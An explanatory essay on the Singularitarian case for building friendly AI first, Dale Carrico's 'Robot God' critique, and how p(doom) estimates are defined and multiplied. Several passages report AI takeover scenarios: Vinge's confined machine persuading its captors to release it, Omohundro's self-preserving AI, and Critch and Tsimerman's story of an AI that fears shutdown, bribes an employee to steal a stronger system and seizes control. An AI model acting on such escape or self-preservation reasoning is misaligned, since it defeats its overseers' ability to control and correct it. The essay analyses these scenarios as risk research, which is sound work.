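# Estimating the Odds of a Superintelligent "Robot God" and the Case for Building a Friendly AI First

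## Where the argument and the name "Robot God" came from

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Mathematicians were predicting one by the 1950s. From about 2000, a small movement called the Singularitarians argued that such a machine was coming and would be dangerous unless its makers deliberately made it friendly. They concluded that careful people should build a friendly one before somebody else built an unfriendly one. Some supporters put odds on these claims. Dale Carrico, a rhetorician who wrote against the movement on his blog Amor Mundi, called the expected machine the "Robot God" and mocked people for calculating "the Robot God Odds" with numbers he thought they had made up.

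### The intelligence explosion and the Singularity

Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage people should expect them to take control. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) includes the remark in a timeline of early arguments about the danger. The statistician I. J. Good worked out in more detail how this might happen.

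In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would then cost many times more, but one with the baby Newton's potential would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, and science would then advance faster than ever before. His guess for the date was 1978. He called it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling, but allowed that he might be wrong and that the world might get only machines that translate, retrieve information and write uninspired poetry.

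He also wanted only one such machine to exist in the end, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. He added that if the machines gave sensible political and economic advice, the world would at last have "an effective deus ex machina". He was a supporter, and he made this joke about a god in the machine 45 years before Carrico did.

"Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", Good's 1965 paper, gave the argument its standard form. According to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, it opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good defined that machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design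 a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that people quoting Good often omit. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

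Nobody built such a machine by the date first predicted, but the argument does not depend on the date. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, revived it with a new date and a new name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, mostly because computer hardware was steadily improving. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, that window has four years left. Vinge described four ways it could happen: an AI might "wake up", a large network might do the same, people might join themselves so closely to computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. Once something smarter than people drove progress, progress would speed up, including progress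 in making smarter things, and human models of the future would stop working. Vinge called this point the Singularity.

Vinge also described what would happen if his forecast failed. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. Engineers would then struggle to automate the design of increasingly complex chips, and hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s.

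Vinge was more pessimistic than Good about control. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and that human extinction was one possible outcome. He argued that confinement would fail because a machine thinking a million times faster than its captors would eventually find some "helpful advice" that led them to release it. Rules built into its mind would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and competition would favor versions without them. Laws against the research would only ensure that someone else got there first. People could still choose the starting conditions, and small choices at that stage could determine the direction of what followed. If the built-in rules did somehow hold, Vinge imagined a universe full of "benevolent gods".

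### The Singularitarians and Friendly AI

The word "Singularitarian" dates from 1991, when the futurist writer Mark Potts used it for anyone who believed in the Singularity. It soon came to mean an activist who expects the Singularity and works to make it turn out well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 20, published "The Singularitarian Principles" on January 1, 2000. That July he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. Its official purpose, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

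Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the Singularity. He began to worry that a superintelligence might not share human morality sometime between 2000 and 2003, according to Timelines. When the Singularity Institute won tax-exempt status in 2001, Yudkowsky announced in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that it was starting to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other projects. Carrico later compared the institute to a church with a collection plate, a comparison the word "evangelize" already suggested.

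*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the founding text of Friendly AI, came out that June. It used the term for AI systems that make real-world plans and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. This was meant to hold however intelligent the system became, which ruled out safeguards that rely on keeping the machine stupid or misinformed, since they would fail as it improved.

He argued for haste because computers get faster every year. Faster computers make it easier to build an AI, since brute force can replace insight, but they don't obviously make it easier to build a friendly one, which takes understanding. At some point any good hacker could make an AI, and after that someone might make one by accident. Waiting therefore favors careless projects. He also expected friendliness to take less than a tenth of the programming effort needed for the rest of the AI, so a careful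 project would not fall far behind a careless one. But with a great excess of computing power, a project could breed an AI by directed evolution instead of designing it, and the safety work would become the slow part. Then, he thought, humanity might survive competition among ten leading projects, but not among a hundred.

Yudkowsky considered and rejected two alternatives, regulating AI and giving it up. He expected regulators to enforce whatever sounded most plausible to a committee, probably a set of unbreakable commands like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and he thought no court could check whether a program was really friendly. The computer scientist Bill Joy had urged giving up the technology in 2000, but Yudkowsky objected that this assumed everyone could agree to stop. If the democracies banned AI, computers would keep getting faster, and a rogue state or a fringe group would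 develop it instead. He concluded that the remaining option was to choose the technology one wanted and speed up its development.

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Hibbard called the neglect of politics "a fundamental error". This was a sober version of a complaint that Carrico later made much more vehemently.

### The argument in five premises

The build-first argument is the claim that careful people should build a friendly superintelligence before others build an unfriendly one. It needs five premises.

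1. Superintelligence will arrive. Good's feedback loop and Vinge's hardware curves were the original grounds for this.
2. It will not be friendly by default. Yudkowsky did not expect machines to hate people or to rebel like film robots. He held that complex human traits are products of evolution and do not appear in source code unless someone puts them there, and the wish to do good is such a trait.
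3. The first one will settle the outcome. If many superintelligences came into being one after another, Yudkowsky argued, it would be like turning over a deck of cards: sooner or later an aggressor turns up and takes everything that an earlier machine does not already defend. He thought a friendly first machine would probably prevent this by acting as a kind of operating system for the whole solar system.
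4. Friendliness can be designed in. It would be something the machine wants, with no leash involved. Nearly everyone agrees that an AI which wipes out humanity is a bad one, so the designers have at least one definite target. Yudkowsky conceded that hitting it was another matter.
5. A careful group can get there first. The brightest researchers would run the most advanced projects, on this view, and would also be the likeliest to see the danger.

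The conclusion depends on all five premises. Without (1), there is nothing to build, and without (2), there is no reason to worry about who builds it. If (3) is false, a friendly machine built second may still be in time. If (4) is false, the careful group has no design to build, and if (5) is false, the group has only added another competitor to the race.

Not everyone who shared the general outlook accepted the whole set. About 600 of them met in San Francisco in September 2007 for the institute's second Singularity Summit. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) reported on the talks for the magazine *Reason*. On (1), the entrepreneur Peter Voss thought AI would almost certainly come within ten years and quite likely within five, which was wrong by any strict reading. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted it would come before 2030. Peter Norvig,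 Google's director of research, pointed out that world economic growth and life expectancy had risen steadily for a century with no sign of acceleration. Kurzweil replied that his forecasts were about information technology. On (2), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would try to preserve itself and acquire resources whatever its other goals, and so might compete dangerously with humans.

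The bioethicist James Hughes held a position closer to the middle. In a talk on the site of the IEET, the think tank he directed, Hughes agreed with most Singularitarians that human-level AI was possible and dangerous, but said he began to disagree with them beyond that point. At the summit he suggested that only governments should own such systems, as with nuclear weapons. Bailey objected that governments could themselves behave like psychopaths, and that nobody could stop every human psychopath from building an AI in secret. Bailey ended by urging readers to support the institute's effort to build a friendly AI first. So by 2007 a reporter for a national magazine could learn nearly all of the build-first argument at a weekend conference.

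### The quarrel on Amor Mundi

Carrico criticized what he called "superlative" technology talk, which inflates real technical prospects into godlike ones. He matched superintelligence with one of the traditional attributes of God. Late that September, a commenter named Nick Tarleton suggested to him that advanced AI and nanotechnology might let small groups reach enormous goals largely on their own, whatever the social forces around them. In *Still More on Superlativity* (2007), Carrico replied that he probably did "decisively disagree", because marginal subcultures do not bring about a particular future by wanting it very hard. This objection denies premise (5) and does not depend on whether superintelligence is possible.

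The main exchange followed on October 29. Michael Anissimov, whom the institute had named its advocacy director in 2004, had defended it in the comments, and Carrico moved the defense to the front page and rebutted it line by line. Anissimov argued that technologies that enhance intelligence were coming and that the only open question was when. He said it should not be hard to imagine enhanced humans or AIs becoming substantially smarter than the smartest people alive, and that their arrival was bound to upset the existing order. If the technology did produce a superintelligence, people had a moral duty to make it as likely as possible that it cared about humanity as a whole and not just about itself or some narrow group. As a historical warning, he pointed to the few thousand Europeans who had enslaved native populations of millions with only somewhat better technology. He wanted such minds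 to have altruistic goals from the beginning, and said the institute was the only organization working on this in a structured way. He added that it was not committed to one mathematical method and would use whatever worked.

Carrico first answered that the "if" was still very much open. Someone could believe the human mind is entirely natural and still doubt that anyone would build another, and a "when" that is far enough off amounts to an "if". He then asked for a definition of Friendly AI in a sentence or two, along with a definition of "intelligence". He wanted to know in what way such an AI would be smarter, how many dimensions smartness has, and how much it depends on having a body. He argued that people working together over networks already showed greater intelligence than any individual, and that supporting this required no breakthrough.

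The complaint about definitions was partly fair. Six years earlier, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) had defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. But that definition is too vague for an engineer to know what to program or a forecaster to know what to look for, and Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine relies on the term "intellectual activities", which he does not define.

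Carrico then wrote that Singularitarians constantly used a "5% risk" to justify passing the collection plate, and that they had made up the figure. The day before, he had parodied this style of reasoning with an invented menace called goofog. The remarks by Anissimov that he was answering contain no figures. Carrico attributed the 5% to the movement in general, and did not say who had estimated it or exactly what the risk was.

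He was most scornful of the plan itself, in which good geniuses would build the good Robot God before bad geniuses, by design or by accident, built the bad one. He called this "like a Robot God arms race" and said the urgency followed automatically once one accepted the stakes. He thought that if the institute ever came close to success, the authorities would shut the laboratory and jail the staff, and he would approve. Otherwise, only corporations and the military would have the money and the permission to build such a thing. He argued that anyone seriously afraid of that should campaign against secret military budgets and for international agreements on automated weapons and malicious software. This is the hardest part of what he wrote that day to dismiss, because he accepts for the sake of argument that the machine could exist and asks who would own it. Anissimov does not answer that question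 in his remarks.

Carrico said he did not claim certainty that the feared events would never happen. Elsewhere on the blog he was less careful, and in effect gave an estimate. He compared two routes to superintelligence, evolution out of computer viruses and deliberate construction, and put both so close to zero that arguing over which was more likely was a waste of time. One of his allies also gave an estimate in the comments, after calling the movement's projections "extremely, extremely dubious". A reader who signed as "Utilitarian" asked for a number. The ally replied that a number would give only a false sense of precision, but then put the chance that an enthusiastic amateur might accidentally write an AI over the Christmas holidays at "a fat zero". "Utilitarian" agreed about the amateur, but wanted a professional survey of opinion among AI researchers, like the ones climate scientists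 had held, and said he would pay for it.

### What a 5% chance could mean

A probability of 5% for something that has never happened is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly a person believes something on a scale from 0 to 1. It cannot be a frequency, because the century cannot be repeated to count how often the event occurs. Good belonged to the Bayesian school of statistics, whose followers start from a personal belief and revise it as evidence comes in. According to Gizmodo, he gave the existence of God a small positive probability, because no evidence could have changed his mind if he had been certain that there was no God. A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. The probability that events A and B both happen is P(A) × P(B given A). Yudkowsky had used this kind of arithmetic in 2001, with invented figures,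 to show how panic misleads people. In his example, one policy has a 5% chance of avoiding a deadly risk altogether and a 95% chance of running into a risk that is 90% fatal, so it ends in disaster with probability 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. A second policy accepts for certain a risk that is 20% fatal. The second is far safer, but he feared that people would choose the first because it offers some hope of no risk at all.

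The distinction changes what the 5% means. If it is the chance of catastrophe given that superintelligence arrives, a person who thinks arrival has one chance in two should put the overall chance at 2.5%. If 5% is instead the overall chance, the same person must think that superintelligence is 10% likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives. Carrico's post mocked Anissimov for piling up one "if" after another. But Anissimov's moral claim was conditional. It was about what people would owe each other if the technology worked, and a reader can accept it while thinking the technology improbable. The objection does apply to the overall odds, which shrink with every "if" that is less than certain. A stated belief can still be a poor one, as when Good, a distinguished Bayesian, guessed 1978.

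In 2007 the argument was a quarrel on one blog, but the institute was already less marginal than its critics suggested. The investor Peter Thiel had matched $100,000 of donations to it in the winter of 2005–06. In 2009 the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* mentioned Friendly AI for the first time. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the donor Jaan Tallinn discussed the institute's work at length. According to Timelines, the first call included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, which now builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and soon changed its strategy. By September 2026 politicians and voters had joined the argument, and the number at its center had a nickname, p(doom), which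 means a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster.

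## Defining the event before giving it odds

The 5% that Carrico mocked in 2007 came without a date, a condition or a clearly stated outcome, so nobody could have checked it afterwards. An estimate needs a clear outcome, a date and any condition it depends on. "AI could be very dangerous" is too vague to score, but "By the end of 2050, AI systems will have killed more than half of humanity" is specific enough to check. Adding "if someone builds a superintelligence by 2040" makes this a different claim, which may have a very different probability.

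### Five events that people confuse

Arrival means somebody builds a superintelligence. Escape from human control is a separate event, because people might still be able to correct the machine or switch it off. Escape need not be bad, since Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would be outside human control even if everything went as he hoped.

The definition of a catastrophe needs a threshold, such as a billion deaths. A catastrophe can also happen without an AI escaping human control. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the raw power a superintelligence would give people, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. A machine that obeys its owner could still help him make a plague. Nielsen thinks many people have wrongly dismissed the whole risk because they find a rogue machine implausible.

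Extinction, the death of everyone, may come long after escape, or never. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tell a story in which AI systems win a world war, keep the surviving humans entertained, and kill them only after building an economy that doesn't need people. The last of the five events is extinction given that superintelligence arrives. Its probability is at least as high as the chance that superintelligence both arrives and causes extinction, and usually higher.

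Suppose someone puts the chance of superintelligence by a certain date at 70%, the chance of catastrophe if it arrives at 20%, and the chance that such a catastrophe kills everyone at 50%. These beliefs yield five figures.

| What the figure measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives | assumed | 70% |
| Catastrophe, if it arrives | assumed | 20% |
| Catastrophe overall | 0.70 × 0.20 | 14% |
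| Extinction, if it arrives | 0.20 × 0.50 | 10% |
| Extinction overall | 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.50 | 7% |

This person could honestly give any of the last four as a p(doom). If one newspaper prints the 20% and another prints the 7%, readers will think the person changed their mind or that two people disagree.

The overall figures also assume that AI cannot cause a catastrophe unless superintelligence arrives. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) disputes this, arguing that increasingly capable systems could conceivably lead to human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. If the person in the example gave weaker AI a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in the 30% of cases where superintelligence does not arrive, the overall estimate would rise by 1.5 points, from 14% to 15.5%.

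The same number can also come from nearly opposite beliefs. Someone who thinks superintelligence is only 10% likely to arrive, but 70% likely to kill everyone if it does, also ends up at 7%. The person in the table gets the same number but expects superintelligence to arrive and thinks it will probably turn out all right. Yudkowsky makes this complaint about p(doom) in a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*.

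A reader's comment on the essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* invents a dialogue between two people who misunderstand each other because they use the term for different events. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning the chance that people lose power to machines. Bob says his is 5%, meaning the chance that machines kill everyone. Bob thinks a loss of power is 95% likely and accepts it for the sake of progress, but Alice leaves believing that he thinks it is 5% likely. They agree about the facts and disagree about whether losing power is acceptable, but neither is clear from the figures they exchanged.

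*In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that the number is a useful shorthand for roughly where somebody stands. If an employee of a leading AI company gives a figure below 1%, the conversation should be about whether there is a danger at all. If the employee says 80%, it should be about what a person in that job ought to do. This works when both people mean the same event. But Alice and Bob's figures were even further apart than these, entirely because they defined the event differently.

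### Dates and conditions

Yudkowsky listed the claims behind his worry about unfriendly AI and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of them he denied. One was that, under scenarios "more plausible than not", there was a possibility of AIs gaining ability very rapidly. Caplan replied in March 2016 that he disagreed with the spirit of this claim but could not quite call it false, because, taken literally, the possibility existed in every scenario. He wished Yudkowsky had given an unconditional probability with a time frame.

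Yudkowsky replied in the comments. He agreed that "possibility" means nothing and that only probabilities matter, but he refused to name a year and said that nobody else had good knowledge of the timing either. As an example, he said that the physicist Enrico Fermi had put useful nuclear power fifty years away only two years before overseeing the first working reactor. If forced to infer a forecast from his own behavior, Yudkowsky said, he seemed to be planning for something 8 to 40 years away, or 2024 to 2056. He added that he set the lower limit partly because he could do very little in less than 8 years.

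Yudkowsky also offered a condition in place of a date. He would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it were still going on two years after an AI passed an unrestricted Turing test. In this test, a judge tries to tell the AI from a person by talking to it, and the conversation can probe every human ability that an hour's talk can reveal. Caplan therefore got a planning window and a conditional forecast with a deadline, but not the unconditional probability. Even the conditional forecast was imprecise, since "pretty shocked" could mean that Yudkowsky gave life as we know it a 10% chance of continuing or a 1% chance.

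The length of the period can matter more than any other part of the definition. *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists versions of the question that cover the next 5 to 10 years and others that cover 80 to 200. It also mentions that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills everyone. A steady risk of 1% a year comes to just under 10% over a decade and about 63% over a century. With no end date, the total approaches 100% for this or any other yearly risk that never falls.

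People can easily drop a forecast's conditions when they repeat it. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, whether superhuman AI would kill everyone if people built it. Soares said yes, if they built it soon, with anything like modern methods and the present understanding of AI. He can firmly believe that and still give a much lower overall estimate of the risk if he thinks people may stop or learn to build it differently. A commenter on the Yudkowsky thread argued that techniques will have changed by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, so an estimate based on today's techniques may greatly overstate the real risk.

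The odds also depend on what people decide to do. Suppose someone expects a 40% risk without a strict treaty and a 10% risk with one, and thinks the treaty has an even chance. Their overall estimate is 25%, which describes neither future and doesn't show that the treaty would remove three-quarters of the risk. This is why Yudkowsky wants what he calls "action-conditional doom". He would rather ask people for the minimum policy that is both necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Commenters rightly pointed out that this question needs defining too, because it doesn't specify whose policy it means, why one policy should be enough, or whether "prevent" means cutting the risk to 10%, 1% or zero. A conditional probability handles the last point more easily because it gives the risk that remains under each policy.

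### How bad "doom" has to be

Many people use p(doom) to mean the probability of "existential catastrophe," a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized. The term covers both extinction and the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. According to *taboo p doom*, this definition groups together very different futures. In one, people survive a plague but never regain their present technology. In another, humanity settles its own galaxy but loses its chance at the rest of the reachable universe. A person who counts the second as doom might report a high p(doom) while expecting nobody to die.

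Soares uses a finer scale that ranks futures by how good they would be. The best class, "strong utopia", requires that people realize at least 95% of the future's potential value, and he defines the lower classes by comparison with concrete imagined worlds. The scale separates a comfortable but wasted future from extinction. Unlike a death toll, it depends on values, so two people who agree on every fact about a future can still put it in different classes.

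In *Five Worlds of AI*, the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak sort the possibilities into five named worlds, from "AI-Fizzle" to "Paperclipalypse", and deliberately give none of them a probability. They say humanity could move from one world to another over time. Anyone adding odds would therefore have to say which year they were for.

Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, and Tsimerman, a mathematician in Toronto, classify only cases of omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. They sort these cases into five classes by who, if anyone, intended to kill, and give a story for each class.

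- **Nobody.** Robots win legal rights, take over the workforce and then politics, and replace farmland with solar panels because it pays better. Most people starve.
- **States.** Governments program fleets of drones to attack whenever an enemy crosses a line. One automatic counterattack sets off another until almost everyone is dead.
- **Institutions.** A robotics company at war with governments releases a disease and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails.
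- **Individuals.** Small groups who want humanity gone rehearse the attack in simulated worlds until they have removed every flaw in the plan.
- **AI itself.** A social media AI, worried that people might shut it off, sends a robot with a bag of cash to bribe an employee of an AI company. The employee steals a more general system for it, and the two machines take over. This is the story that ends with the entertained survivors.

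Critch and Tsimerman say that every omnicide falls into at least one class. Some fall into several, so they put each case in the first class it fits, in the order above. This lets the five probabilities add up to the total without double counting, but it also means that the order affects the size of each one. For example, if a government and an AI both intend the killing, the case is counted under states. Reversing the order would raise the figure for AI and lower the one for states, even if the actual risks stayed the same.

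Omnicide differs slightly from extinction. It includes a disaster that a few thousand people survive, but not a slow disappearance through falling birth rates, which Critch and Tsimerman set aside because killing would be more abrupt.

Only the last class closely matches the Singularitarians' fear of a machine with its own hostile plans. Caplan found it plausible that some AIs would be dangerously "un-nice", but only because governments would make them that way on purpose, and this scared him no more than the nasty governments that already exist. He could give a real probability to disasters caused by states using AI and almost none to those caused by an AI acting on its own plans, a difference that would be lost in a single figure for extinction from AI.

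### Whether anyone can define it at all

Carrico raised a more basic objection, doubting that the event was coherent enough to define. In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, Carrico (2007) described three futurist hopes as restatements of traditional attributes of God: superintelligence of omniscience, superlongevity (an enormously extended life) of omnipotence, and superabundance (plenty for everyone) of omnibenevolence. Theologians have never reconciled the three divine attributes. If God can do anything, it is hard to see how God can know everything in advance, and if God is also perfectly good, it is hard to explain why terrible things happen.

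Carrico granted that no technology could literally deliver any of this. He charged that futurists scale the divine attributes down until they sound possible, much as a child pictures God as an old man with a beard, while the excitement still comes from the original attributes. Any real content in the word "superintelligence" must then come from ordinary knowledge that people have worked out together.

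Carrico (2013), in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, added a non-theological argument that no enhancement serves every purpose. An enhancement that helps with some purposes hinders others, as when years of training make a good athlete but leave less time for everything else. He was writing about enhanced humans, but the point also applies to a machine that is supposed to be better at nearly every intellectual task.

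*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), by the scholar of religion Robert Geraci, documents the religious pattern in much more detail, using popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil and others. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses promise that God will soon defeat evil, set up a new kingdom and give people glorified bodies so they can live there forever. In the books Geraci studied, evolution soon overcomes the limits of the body, a virtual world replaces the physical one, people live forever by copying their minds into machines, and simulation brings back the dead. Nearly all these writers reject the God of the Bible, though Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest". *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) reduces the pattern to four parts: a split between mind and body, unhappiness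 with the body's limits, a glorious new world of computation, and humans who enter it as uploaded minds.

The apocalyptic pattern fits Kurzweil better than Yudkowsky. In an apocalypse, the ending is fixed in advance and good, at least for the righteous. Yudkowsky thought the ending was open and would be bad unless somebody did difficult technical work.

The contradictions that Carrico found come from the prefix "omni-". The definition of superintelligence only compares a machine with the best humans, and a machine could far exceed every living mathematician without knowing everything. The writer Damien Broderick had made the same point about immortality, in a remark that a commenter quoted under *A Superlative Schema* (2007), the version of the essay on Carrico's blog. Broderick said that immortality defined as being unable to die is a contradiction for anything made of parts, but that the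 contradiction comes from this "crypto-religious" definition.

Carrico's point about purposes is harder to answer, and the best reply is to name the purposes. Critch and Tsimerman's stories contain several abilities that people could check for one at a time: whether robots can do almost any human job, whether AI systems do most of the research at AI companies, and whether a fleet of robots can mine and manufacture enough to build more robots. Yudkowsky's hour-long conversation is another such test. None of these tests requires a theory of intelligence, let alone an idea of omniscience. Carrico himself told another commenter that he accepted models and foresight, provided they left room for many different futures.

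A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. Geraci doesn't claim otherwise, and says the promises of these books matter "whether or not they are plausible". But if people who grew up with apocalyptic stories would expect a machine apocalypse whether or not one was coming, the number of people who expect it is weak evidence that it is coming. Geraci's comparison with Japan gives this some support, because expectations seem to vary with the local religion even though what machines can do is the same everywhere. Shinto and Buddhist ideas shape how people in Japan think about robots, and they welcome robots into public life without the Western story of salvation.

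A forecaster who still finds "superintelligence" too vague can define the outcome without it. Whether AI systems have killed more than half of humanity by 2050 depends on a count of the dead, not on how intelligent the systems were. Carrico's objection would then apply only to the figures defined in terms of its arrival (the 70%, 20% and 10% in the example). But multiplying by the chance of arrival to get the overall odds, as the example did, brings the vague term back in.

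## Multiplying the steps of the argument

The most common way to estimate the odds of an AI catastrophe is to split the story into steps, give each step a probability and multiply. The rule for two events extends to three, as P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), and to longer chains in the same way. Anyone estimating the last factor has to assume that all the earlier steps have already happened. The rule is a theorem, so arguments about the method are about what people put into it.

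### Anna Salamon's 7%

Anna Salamon, who had recently joined the Singularity Institute's research staff, gave both the first and the last talk at its 2009 Singularity Summit. In the last one she made a back-of-the-envelope calculation of how much it was worth to think carefully about AI. A reader of the discussion site LessWrong repeated her inputs in *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*:

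- 80% that somebody eventually builds AI, before humanity dies of something else
- 80% that AI without safeguards kills us
- 40% that people manage to make the safeguards
- 30% that the work already under way makes the difference

The product is 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.0768, or 7.7%. People who heard the talk quoted it as 7% but disagreed about what it measured. A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) wrote that Salamon had put the risk from AI at 7% and added, "I guess she means a 7 percent chance of the world ending." The LessWrong reader thought it was the chance that the institute's current work would save the world.

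The third factor shows that the LessWrong reader was right. Salamon multiplied by the chance that the safeguards work. Somebody calculating the chance of doom would multiply by the chance that they fail, which is 60%, and would have no use for the fourth factor at all. Her inputs divide the future like this:

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, or AI that is harmless even without safeguards | 1 − 0.80 × 0.80 | 36.0% |
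| Dangerous AI, and no safeguards | 0.64 × 0.60 | 38.4% |
| Dangerous AI, and safeguards that people would have made anyway | 0.64 × 0.40 × 0.70 | 17.9% |
| Dangerous AI, and safeguards that depended on current work | 0.64 × 0.40 × 0.30 | 7.7% |

On Salamon's inputs, the chance that AI kills us is 38.4%, five times the 7.7% that the reporter mistook for it. If the institute's work became twice as likely to make the difference, the 7.7% would double, which the reporter's reading would wrongly treat as a doubling of the chance that AI kills us.

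The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Halving all four, to 40%, 40%, 20% and 15%, reduces their product sixteenfold, to about 0.5%, and nearly eliminates the case for funding the institute. The chance of doom falls only threefold, to 12.8%, because halving the chance of safeguards leaves a larger share of the dangerous futures unprotected.

Salamon had explained the second factor in her opening talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*. She argued that a very intelligent machine would rearrange its surroundings to suit its goals, and that most ways of rearranging people, or the things people need, would kill them. She didn't think the machine would keep humans as trading partners, because it could design better ones. She also didn't expect it to ignore us as we ignore ants, since people have left less of nature alone as they have found more uses for it. These are reasons to think the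 probability is high, but they would support 60% or 99% about as well as 80%.

One commenter on LessWrong said that statements like "Probability that AI will kill us = 80%" had no content. Another replied that the figure was Salamon's, as the post had said, and quoted it as the probability that "AI without safeguards" will kill us. The post's list leaves out "without safeguards". The third factor makes little sense without that condition, because people could not make safeguards after AI had killed them.

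The post also extended the calculation to two possible worlds. In a "clean" world, which its author thought 20% likely, intelligence is a definite quantity that a theory can capture, and Salamon's figures apply. In a "messy" world, 60% likely, intelligence depends on its surroundings, and the inputs are 70%, 80%, 30% and 20%, which multiply to about 3%. Weighting each result by the probability of its world gives 1.4% for the clean one and 1.8% for the messy one. But the author thought the two couldn't simply be added. The Singularity Institute was working on clean AI and, he believed, discouraging work on the messy kind, so its efforts might do harm in a messy world. Salamon's calculation leaves out this possible harm because it multiplies only the probabilities of the conditions under which the work helps, so its result can't be negative.

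In 2010 Alexander Kruel, another LessWrong reader, asked the institute in *What I would like the SIAI to publish* for a concise mathematical statement of the reasoning that had made Friendly AI its top priority, with its probabilities and an account of how it had reached them. He wanted a formula with variables, so that other people could enter their own values and compare AI with dangers such as global warming. He did not require figures that would survive academic review. One reader objected that running made-up numbers through a formula would not give them any better basis. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had criticized the institute, predicted that a formal version would leave the conclusion so uncertain that it supported neither alarm nor complacency.

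### Ranges instead of single numbers

The institute had already built something close to what Kruel wanted, though only for the question of when AI would arrive. The Uncertain Future was a web application in which users entered a probability distribution for each part of the problem. Salamon and several others, including Michael Anissimov, whom Carrico had rebutted line by line, developed it in the summer of 2008 and announced it in December 2009.

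*Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) described how the program worked. Users drew separate curves for how long computer chips would keep improving at the historical rate, how much computing it takes to model a brain, and how likely a nuclear war or similar disruption was. Expert opinions appeared beside the input boxes for users who knew nothing about a topic such as nuclear war. The program then combined the curves and simulated the future until it reached AI, a catastrophe or the year 2070. Many users found that the future they considered the main one had less than half of the total probability under their own estimates.

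According to The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it is better to estimate both the pieces and the whole than to rely on one method. If the total people build from the pieces is wildly different from their impression of the whole, at least one of the two is wrong, and they can look for the reason. Two people who disagree can also find out which piece they disagree about.

According to the same page, the model had a serious flaw because it treated the user's uncertainties as independent. One discovery could change several of them at once. For example, if a working copy of a brain needs every neuron, it will take more computing power and better scanning than if a rough copy is enough. This can greatly change an estimate made by multiplying probabilities. If two steps each have a 50% chance, the chance of both happening is 25% if they are independent, but 50% if they always happen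 together.

In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011), Nielsen instead used ranges to show which odds a reasonable person could hold, without giving his own. He treated Vinge's argument as a chain of three events: human-level AI within 100 years, then rapid self-improvement far beyond human intelligence, then a transformation that ends the human era.

| Step | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
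|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI within 100 years | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| Rapid self-improvement, given human-level AI | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| The Singularity, given self-improvement | 20–90% | 30–80% |
| All three | 0.2–73% | 1–51% |

Nielsen's bounds came from an argument about overconfidence. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. A person who gives human-level AI a 1% chance is claiming to know something deep about how thought works and why computers can't do it, and Nielsen thought nobody knew that yet. He had the same objection to an estimate of 99%. The lowest estimate he could take seriously for the Singularity was therefore one in 500, which he thought was still "edging into the realm of a serious possibility". This figure isn't a p(doom), because it includes futures in which everything goes wonderfully.

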